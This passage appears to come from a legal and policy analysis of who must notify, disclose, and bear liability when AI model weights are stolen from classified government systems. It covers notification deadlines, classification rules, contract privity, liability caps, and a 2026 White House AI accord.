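Little is public about the terms for classified work. OpenAI has published parts of its Pentagon contract, and those parts do not include a duty to report leaks. The "information sharing" provision in the four 2025 agreements might cover leaks, but a general promise to share data is much weaker than a duty to report by a deadline.

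Other agencies that run the same model on their own networks could also be left uninformed. A thief who studies the stolen copy may find weaknesses that work against all of them, but FedRAMP's rules only direct the host to notify agencies whose interests the incident directly affects through their data. The developer is the one organisation sure to know who else has the model, so if an agency does not tell the developer about the theft, the other agencies may not find out either.

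### Unexplained reads on a Monday morning

At 09:00 on a Monday, the host of the trillion-parameter model reviews the weekend's logs and finds three complete reads of the weights file that server restarts don't explain. The host is publicly traded, and the developer has signed the EU Code and sells the same model in Europe. The events after 09:00 are invented, but the deadlines follow from the rules above.

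| Time | Event | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The host finds the reads | It must report immediately once it recognises a cyber incident |
| Monday 10:00 | The host tells the agency and the Pentagon | This satisfies the cloud clause and probably the cleared-contractor rule |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Investigators find that somebody connected a portable drive | The host must promptly tell the FBI if it suspects espionage |
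| Wednesday 16:00 | The host decides that the incident is material | Its four business days start |
| Thursday 09:00 | 72 hours have passed | Nothing is due: the 72-hour clause covers unclassified systems, and CIRCIA's rule is not in force |
| Friday 11:00 | The agency lets the host tell the developer | The EU Code's five days start; the California and New York clocks do not, because nobody is hurt |
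| Next Tuesday | The host's fourth business day | Its public filing is due, unless the attorney general has postponed it |
| Next Wednesday 11:00 | Five days after the developer heard | The developer's report to the EU AI Office is due |

The developer hears about the theft 98 hours after the host found it, and only because the agency agreed. If the agency had refused, the EU clock would not have started, and no one would have broken a rule. The developer might then have learned of the theft when the public did, from the host's filing on Tuesday. The attorney general might well postpone that filing, and the developer could then wait for months. The host's 90-day duty to preserve forensic images might end before the developer could ask for a closer examination.

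If the same discovery were made on an unclassified Class D cloud, the host's deadline would depend on which FedRAMP rule it followed. Under the older rule, its report would be due at 10:00. Under the 2026 rules, it would first have to decide whether the incident was likely to affect agencies' data. FedRAMP requires it to decide "promptly" but sets no specific deadline, and the 15-minute clock starts only after that decision. A host that decided at 11:30 that ag

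encies' data was likely to be affected would have until 11:45 to report. If it concluded that the reads affected only the weights, it would not have to report to FedRAMP. The host should be slow to conclude this, because a technician who could open the weights file may have been able to open the agency's files too.

This arrangement gives the host a reason to delay its decision, because the host controls when the 15-minute deadline starts. The older rule had less of this problem because it covered suspected incidents, so a host could not delay notice while it checked whether a faulty script had caused the reads.

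The developer's own cleared employees make the timing even harder. Suppose one working at the site sees the storage log on Monday afternoon. The law often treats what employees learn at work as known to their company, so the EU Code's five-day deadline may start then, making the report due on Saturday. But the employee may not be allowed to tell anyone at the company's offices, including the people who write such reports. A developer that places staff on a classified network should agree with the agency beforehand on what those employees may disclose and to whom.

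### Terms that would close the gap

A contract could require notice to the developer without much burden on anyone else. The host should have to give notice when it cannot explain a mismatch within a few hours, because proof of theft could take weeks. It would tell the developer's named cleared employees at the same time as the agency, or within 24 hours at the latest. It could also send the developer's offices an unclassified message that contains no details and asks them to contact the company's staff at the site.

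With prompt notice, the developer could help protect the remaining copies, warn other customers and start looking for the model online. In the Monday example, a 24-hour limit would have let this work begin on Tuesday morning instead of Friday.

The agency's best objection to notifying the developer is that the thief may work there. The developer's cleared employees have access to the site and know the model well, so they would be natural suspects, and notifying the wrong person could ruin a counterintelligence inquiry. The contract could let the agency delay notice in such a case if a named official approved the delay in writing and reconsidered it every week. Without such limits on delay, the developer would be no better off than it is now.

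A developer that finds its model for sale should also notify every host and agency that has a copy, since any of them could be the source. The same 24-hour limit would be reasonable. The AI laws above give the developer no general duty to tell the agencies that use the model. If it holds a facility clearance, it has to report possible espionage at its own locations to the FBI, but it may not know where the leak occurred.

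Supporters of the host as main custodian would probably want the host to confirm a leak before telling the developer, to spare everyone false alarms. Those who favour developer control would want the developer to receive the raw alerts. Full government control would leave any notice to the agency's discretion. Joint custody would mostly remove the need for notification, because all three parties can read the register of copies and would see an unexplained entry at the same time. That works only if the register receives the storage logs automatically, since a technician who steals a copy will not record it.

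## What classification does to disclosure

A company that wants to warn others about stolen weights may find that the government has classified the theft. A contract or reporting law that requires notice does not permit the company to reveal classified information.

### What the government may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, contains most of the US rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* still treated it as the governing order in September 2026. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. Under the order, reproduced in the National Archives' *Classified National Security Information* (2009), information must meet four conditions:

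- an official with the authority to classify makes the decision;
- the government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it;
- the information concerns one of eight subjects, such as military operations, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems and installations;
- the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause.

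If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, officials should leave it unclassified. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

Weights that a company trained for the commercial market will normally fail the ownership condition. Giving an agency a copy probably doesn't change that, because the order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated these weights. The contractor rule in eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification* also allows something a company develops outside a classified contract to be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received. A general-purpose model trained on public and licensed text contains no such information. The government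 could, however, classify a version that an agency fine-tuned on classified documents.

The government can also restrict commercial weights without classifying them. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company suspended access for every customer.

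Information about a breach is much easier to classify. The government produces the investigation reports or has them produced, the vulnerabilities of its systems are a listed subject for classification, and the damage from disclosure is easy to describe. The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment gives limited protection because it depends on the official's motive. An official may classify a report on a badly configured storage server to protect other servers with the same flaw, even if the report also embarrasses the agency.

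| Information | Can the government classify it? |
|---|---|
| General-purpose commercial weights | Normally no |
| Weights fine-tuned on classified documents | Yes |
| A list of which models run at which classified sites | Often, even if each entry is unclassified alone |
| The fact that someone copied weights from a Secret system | Probably |
| How investigators detected the copying | Probably |
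| A copy for sale online that the developer found by itself | Normally no |

The order requires officials to set a date or event for declassification. If they cannot choose an earlier one, the usual period is ten years. A stolen model would have lost nearly all its commercial value by then, so an event such as "when every site has fixed the flaw" would make more sense for a theft of weights.

### The developer's file on a Secret drive

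Security staff normally treat any drive that has been in a Secret system as Secret, because it may hold traces of classified data. In the trillion-parameter example, they would treat the drive holding the one-terabyte file as Secret, but the weights themselves would not become classified. The developer can still sell the same model elsewhere, but its cleared employees cannot take a copy of the file home.

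If the file's checksum still matches the original, the agency has added nothing to it. The agency could then release the file through a reviewed transfer, but with little point, since the developer already has an identical copy.

A thief who takes only the weights has stolen a trade secret but perhaps no classified information. The government may still classify when, where and how the theft happened.

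### What a cleared company may say

A classified contract comes with a classification guide, which lists the information that needs protection. The government agency that awarded the contract has final authority over the guide, and the company must follow it. Employees mark new documents according to the guide, which is called derivative classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with available figures, a ratio of more than 800 to one. An employee consulting the guide is therefore likely to decide how to mark an incident report. If the guide does not mention stolen weights, a cautious employee will probably protect everything as Secret and ask the agency, which has 30 days to decide.

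A company that thinks the agency has classified too much can object in writing. If it gets no answer within 60 days, it can ask the government office that oversees its security for help, and after 120 days it can appeal to an interagency panel. The agency may not punish the company for objecting, but the company has to keep the information secret in the meantime. The host must preserve forensic images for 90 days, which could end before the objection is resolved.

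Unclassified details may need approval too. A long-standing clause in Pentagon contracts bars companies from releasing unclassified information about the contract without written permission, which they must request at least ten business days before release. A publicly traded host has four business days to report a material incident, so it would need the Pentagon to answer unusually quickly.

Employees with a clearance are also personally bound by a non-disclosure agreement, which normally lasts for life. If they break it, they can lose their clearance and their job. Under the Espionage Act, deliberately giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it can lead to ten years in prison. These duties continue after a press report, because leaked information stays classified until the government declassifies it. If a newspaper reported the theft, the host's spokesperson might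 be unable even to confirm it.

The table gives the likely position if the government classifies the theft and has not approved any statement about it.

| Audience | What the company can probably do |
|---|---|
| Board | Brief directors who have clearances and a need to know; keep the details from the rest |
| Investors | Leave classified facts out of a filing, as securities rules allow, but not claim that no serious incident has occurred |
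| Insurers | Warn that a claim may follow, if the warning itself reveals nothing classified |
| Other customers | Recommend security measures without giving the reason |
| State regulators | Report what it learned from unclassified sources |

Directors who know about a material theft also cannot trade the company's shares until the theft is public, and they may be unable to explain why.

The developer has more freedom to disclose the theft if it discovers it independently. If its staff find the model for sale online and know nothing about any investigation, their finding contains no classified information, so they can normally tell customers and regulators. But if a cleared colleague had told them where to look, the government could argue that the finding was based on classified information. A developer would therefore benefit from keeping the team that searches for leaked models separate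 from the employees who work at classified sites.

### Whether secrecy helps

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects sources. If the US government learned of the theft from an agent inside a foreign intelligence service, an announcement could get the agent arrested or killed. Secrecy also gives investigators time to watch a suspect who does not know the theft has been discovered.

Officials may also want to avoid confirming to the thief that the weights are genuine. This reason is weaker for weights than for a stolen document, because someone with the complete file can run it and see how well it works. Confirmation would still help a thief who had only fragments, or who wanted to sell the file to a buyer worried about fake weights of the kind Anthropic planned to plant.

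Secrecy puts everyone else who holds the same weights at risk. Suppose the thief used a flaw that ten other sites share, and each site has a 2% chance per week of being broken into through that flaw. If secrecy delays the warning by eight weeks, the chance of at least one more break-in is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Another break-in could do further damage even if a second theft of the same model might add little, because the other sites may hold newer models and also have their own agencies' data to protect.

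These two sets of interests conflict less than they seem to. The other sites need to know about the flaw within days, but they do not need to know who the thief was or how the government found out. A good rule would be to disclose the flaw quickly and classify the rest for as long as necessary.

### Secret arrangements with AI companies in 2026

There is no publicly known theft of model weights from a classified system, or case in which classification stopped a developer from reporting such a theft. The government's testing of new models provides the best recent evidence of how it handles information it shares with AI companies.

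President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before companies release them to other trusted partners. That access comes with requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and non-disclosure, so the framework may well contain rules for protecting models that the government is testing.

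The government then became less open about testing. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal unit for testing AI, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 4 August officials reviewed the draft framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The next day, Tucker (2026) described the arrangements as "secret safety measures" in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

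Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that had not been at the briefings might refuse to take part because they knew too little. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported critics' warnings that the government might be deciding who gets a head start.

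Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July.

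The government cited three exemptions for the framework. One covers properly classified information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. Another covers information that a separate law protects, and the third covers internal deliberations or legally privileged material.

Classifying the benchmark is easy to defend, since developers could train a model to pass a published test and foreign rivals could learn which abilities worry the NSA. The reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. Under Executive Order 13526, if classified material makes up only a small part of a document, officials are to put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part for release, although it had discussed a draft with a group of companies. RUSI contrasts this with the EU,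 where published law sets out the AI Office's powers to examine models.

This evidence concerns tests before release, not stolen weights, but it suggests that a developer should not expect the government to volunteer information about an incident. That strengthens the case for a contractual duty to notify.

### Ways to warn people without revealing secrets

In a *cleared briefing*, the agency gives classified details to cleared employees of other hosts and developers. They can learn exactly what happened but may be unable to tell the engineers who have to fix the problem. Companies without cleared staff, including most foreign ones, would hear nothing.

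A *sanitised notice* leaves out the classified details, so it can go to more people. For example, it could tell every site with a certain version of the model to change its storage keys and look for complete reads of the weights since March that no restart explains. This wouldn't reveal how anyone detected the theft, and it would reveal where the theft happened only if a single site had that version.

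The June executive order also created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches. It could send out such notices, but its legal basis may not be secure. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the government says the programme requires statutory protections that were due to expire as early as 30 September unless Congress acted.

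Federal law generally requires agencies to notify congressional committees of a major information security incident within seven days, and they can put classified details in a classified annex. It is unclear whether the theft of a company's weights from a Secret system would count as major if no government data was lost. Notifying Congress would not itself warn other sites, though Congress could ask why the agency had not warned them.

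All of these methods work faster if the parties agree on the wording before an incident. The contractor rule allows companies to help draft the classification guide if the government office overseeing their security agrees. The developer and host could propose that the possible exposure of a named model version be unclassified, while the site, the suspect and the method of detection be Secret. An employee could then send a warning the same day without waiting for a ruling.

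The guide would also need an entry for the register of copies that joint custody depends on. A complete list of classified sites and their models could be classified, in which case the developer's managers could not read it. The register could identify each site by a number, and only the agency and the developer's cleared employees would know which site each number refers to.

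## How contracts divide the liability

Classification can keep a developer from learning that its weights leaked. Even if it does learn, it may recover very little, because its contracts largely determine whom it can claim against and for how much.

### Who can claim against whom

In the trillion-parameter example, the defence agency buys a finished service from the host, and the host licenses the model from the developer. The agency and the developer have no contract with each other. US law normally lets a company bring contract claims against the government only if the two have a direct contractual relationship, which lawyers call *privity*. If the weights leak through the agency's carelessness, the developer generally can't sue the agency for breach of contract.

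The developer can ask the host to bring the claim on its behalf. Under the rule from *Severin v. United States* (1943), this works only if the host would itself owe the developer something for the loss. A developer that gives up all claims against the host may therefore also lose this way of recovering from the government. It can avoid this with a contract term requiring the host to pass on whatever it recovers from the agency, but the host would still have to sue one of its own customers.

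If the developer is the prime contractor and the host is its subcontractor, the developer can claim against the agency directly, but it is also responsible to the agency for the host's mistakes. An integrator adds another company to the chain of contracts. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI among the system's tools. A developer whose model is supplied this way might have a contract only with Palantir.

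The simplest remedy is a short confidentiality agreement between the agency and the developer, alongside the main contract. In England, two parties can instead use a 1999 law to name an outsider in their contract and give it the right to enforce a term.

A direct contract also limits what the developer can do in a dispute. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the claim is resolved. A prime contractor that blamed the agency for a leak would have to keep supplying the model. If it let a 30-day key expire instead, it would probably breach the contract, and the agency could record the failure in the performance reports that officials consult before awarding new contracts.

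### What the public terms cover

Little is public about liability in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four developers. OpenAI's was an "other transaction", a type of agreement mostly exempt from ordinary procurement rules, so the standard disputes clause applies only if the parties included it.

Under government-wide deals in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for $1. These deals matter less here because the developer keeps the weights.

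AWS's public standard customer agreement would apply to a developer that rented machines on ordinary terms. It has long excluded liability for the value of customers' content and capped other liability at 12 months' fees. Since weights are content, the developer might recover nothing for their value. Large developers presumably negotiate better terms.

In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The section lists model weights among the things to protect and covers companies that host AI as well as those that develop it. That makes it the most promising legal basis for a custody clause, but the act leaves the details to the framework and later contract rules.

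| Terms | Who must protect the weights | Liability cap | Audit rights | Deletion duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 2025 agreements | Unknown; public copies are heavily redacted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| $1 chatbot deals, 2025 | The developer, in practice | Unknown | Unknown | None needed; the agency has no copy |
| AWS's standard customer agreement | The customer, for its own content | 12 months' fees; value of content excluded | Outside auditors' reports | Mostly the customer's task |
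| General Services Administration's draft clause, June 2026 | No specific duty described | Covers only the cost of removing a model | Government may test the model | Contractor certifies deletion, presumably of government data |
| Defence authorisation act, section 1513 | Developers and hosts, under a future framework | None set | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |

### The General Services Administration's draft clause

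The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has proposed the most detailed public clause on AI models. It issued a draft in March 2026 and a revision in June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents the June text as a way to gather comments before any formal rulemaking. The clause would probably apply to GSA's government-wide contracts, so it would cover the defence agency's purchase in the example only if the agency used one of those contracts.

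Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe separate terms for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. The prime contractor must pass the terms on to every company in these roles, or get a signed statement that the company meets them. A developer with no government contract would therefore take on duties to protect the government's data. Letson and colleagues describe no matching duty on the agency or the host to protect the developer's weights.

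Under the June draft, the contractor keeps ownership of the underlying model and need not disclose its weights. The government's licence covers only the purposes of the contract, whereas the earlier draft allowed use "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). These terms help the contractor resist a demand for the weights, but they do not help much once the weights are on a government network.

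The March draft would also have overridden a seller's own licence terms on AI, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. A developer that had put custody duties in its standard licence could have lost them without noticing.

Under the June draft, the prime contractor must tell the government's contracting officer within 72 hours about any known breach of the clause in its supply chain, but nobody has to tell the developer. When the contract ends, the contractor must certify secure deletion in writing. The government's licence ends then too, so GSA could reasonably require the agency and its host to give the developer the same kind of certificate for the weights.

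Under the draft, the contractor may have to pay for removing the model if the government ends the contract for cause, after a written warning and a chance to fix the problem. The draft protects the contractor by capping this payment at a percentage of the contract's value. GSA left the percentage blank for the contracting officer to fill in. With a 10% cap, the contractor on a $50 million contract could owe up to $5 million.

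The draft also requires audit logs that track processing without showing any government data. A host that kept such logs could share them with the developer without revealing the agency's questions.

### Who owns a fine-tuned model

The Pentagon's rights in software and technical data depend largely on who paid to develop them. For commercial software, it normally accepts the licence the company offers other customers. Developers of closed models rarely license the weights themselves to ordinary customers, so the Pentagon may have no customary licence to accept and have to negotiate one with the developer.

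If the Pentagon pays for all the development of non-commercial software, it normally gets *unlimited rights*, which include the right to give the software to anyone. If it shares the cost with the contractor, it usually gets *government purpose rights*, which let it share the software for government work and normally become unlimited after five years.

These rules could expose the weights if the Pentagon pays to fine-tune the trillion-parameter model. If the fine-tuning produces a small add-on file, the Pentagon can own that file while the developer keeps the rest. But if it changes all trillion weights, nobody can separate the Pentagon's part from the developer's, and the Pentagon might claim a right to give the whole file to a rival company for maintenance.

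The Pentagon has a practical reason to want broad rights. Trope cites a 2006 report in which government auditors found that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to maintain aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22 the way they wanted. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to negotiating rights in AI systems. But an agency can often maintain an AI system with rights to the add-on file, the test results and the surrounding software, without a right to disclose the original weights.

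A written label can also help the developer. When the government gives a contractor software or technical data with a restrictive marking, one DFARS clause lets the company named on the marking sue that contractor directly for unauthorised disclosure. If the agency supplied marked weights to a company that ran the agency's servers, the developer could sue that company for disclosing them without authorisation, despite having no contract with it. It is unsettled whether weights count as software, technical data or neither under these rules, so the contract should define them.

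### A cap compared with the cost of training

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4. Suppose the trillion-parameter model cost the same to train and the contract caps the host's liability for stolen weights at one year's fees.

| Annual fees | Maximum payment | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | Practically zero |
| $5 million | $5 million | 1% |
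| $50 million | $50 million | 10% |
| $200 million, the full ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon agreement | $200 million | 41% |

Training cost is only a rough measure of the loss. The developer still has its own copy and can keep selling the model, but a rival with the stolen copy may benefit from research that cost far more than the final training run.

The cap reduces how much a host has reason to spend on security. Suppose a new control would cut the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.5%. If the host were liable for the full $490 million, the control would save it an average of $2.45 million a year. With a $5 million cap, the average saving would be $25,000 a year. The host has other reasons to prevent a theft, but its liability alone would not justify spending more than that on the control each year.

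Unlimited liability is also unrealistic. At a 1% yearly chance of theft, the host's expected loss would be $4.9 million a year, almost its entire fee on a $5 million contract. It would have to roughly double its price or refuse the work. Cloud customers with bargaining power often negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches. A contract for weights could set that cap at a fixed sum. To make the host pay most for the failures it could most easily have prevented, the contract could remove the cap if the host skipped a specific duty, such as two-person approval.

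### Suing the government over a leak

If an agency employee leaves a storage server open to the wrong users, a developer with a direct contract could claim for breach, provided the agency had promised to protect the weights. The developer would have to prove its loss and show that both sides could have foreseen it when they signed. Courts often reject claims for profits lost from other customers as too remote, so recording in the contract what the model cost and why its secrecy matters would help.

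Without a contract, the developer could try the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. The act does not cover contractors' negligence, which rules out claims over the host's technician in the earlier examples and probably over the staff of the company that runs Los Alamos. It also bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, such as how much to spend on security. That bar does not apply if an employee broke a specific mandatory rule, so the developer would have a better case if the agency's own rules required two people to approve every copy. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit let a drug company pursue a claim that the Food and Drug Administration had put its trade secrets on a public website. The developer must file its claim with the agency within two years, which usually run from when it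 knew or should have known of the injury.

Trade-secret law is more useful against a thief than against a careless custodian. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows claims against someone who steals a secret or uses it knowing it was stolen, and a careless custodian has usually done neither. The act does not cover lawful government activity, and courts have been unwilling to read it as allowing suits against the United States. A developer also has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, which is harder if it delivered them without custody terms.

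The Fifth Amendment offers another possible claim, because the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The court found that using or disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when a statute expressly promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted without that promise.

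A developer should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it delivers the weights. Even then, *Monsanto* would mainly help if the agency deliberately gave the weights to another company. Courts generally require the government to have intended the loss, or the loss to be the direct and probable result of something it authorised, and an employee's careless mistake usually meets neither test.

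Secrecy can defeat even a good claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding whether a defence is valid, the court should grant neither side relief. A court might do the same in a lawsuit over stolen weights if the case depended on how a network classified Secret worked, and the developer would then bear its own loss.

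### Indemnity and insurance

A stolen model could also lead to claims from third parties, for example if somebody used it to attack a hospital. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A developer might want the agency to agree to cover such claims if the weights leak from a government system.

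Agencies usually can't make an open-ended promise of this kind, because federal law bars them from committing money that Congress has not provided. If a contractor puts such a promise in its ordinary terms of service, a standard clause makes it unenforceable.

The main exception is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets some departments indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. Where insurance does not pay, the standard clause covers third-party claims and damage to the contractor's property, but not lost profits or losses caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers. It can also cover a subcontractor if the contracting officer approves in writing.

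To get the indemnity, a developer would have to persuade senior officials that hosting its model was unusually hazardous, and the contract would have to define the risk. Persuading them would be easier for a model that could help to make biological weapons than for one that summarises documents. Even then, the indemnity would mainly protect the developer from other people's claims and would not compensate it for losing its lead over competitors.

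Insurance has similar gaps. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigators, lawyers and lost business while systems are down, but many exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks, and foreign states are the most likely to steal weights from a Secret network. The amount of cover available is also limited. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

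### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks these controls;
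- an outside auditor that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work.

The companies later agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

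The word "deployment" is broad enough to include a copy on a Secret network, but the controls concern what a model might do, such as hacking into other systems. Mascellino mentions no commitment to prevent the theft of weights. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest hosts, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Google is the only signatory that is both a major developer and a major government cloud host.

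Duball reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord gives a developer no right to compensation from a host or an agency, so it is a poor substitute for a contract.

The audits could still help. An auditor would need a security clearance and the agency's permission to inspect the Secret servers, but could review the developer's hosting contracts without either. The auditor could check whether each contract names a custodian for the weights and requires notice of a leak and proof of deletion. The signatories could also include these terms in the minimum standards due in January. A host can easily refuse them when one developer asks, but would find it harder if most of the leading developers did.
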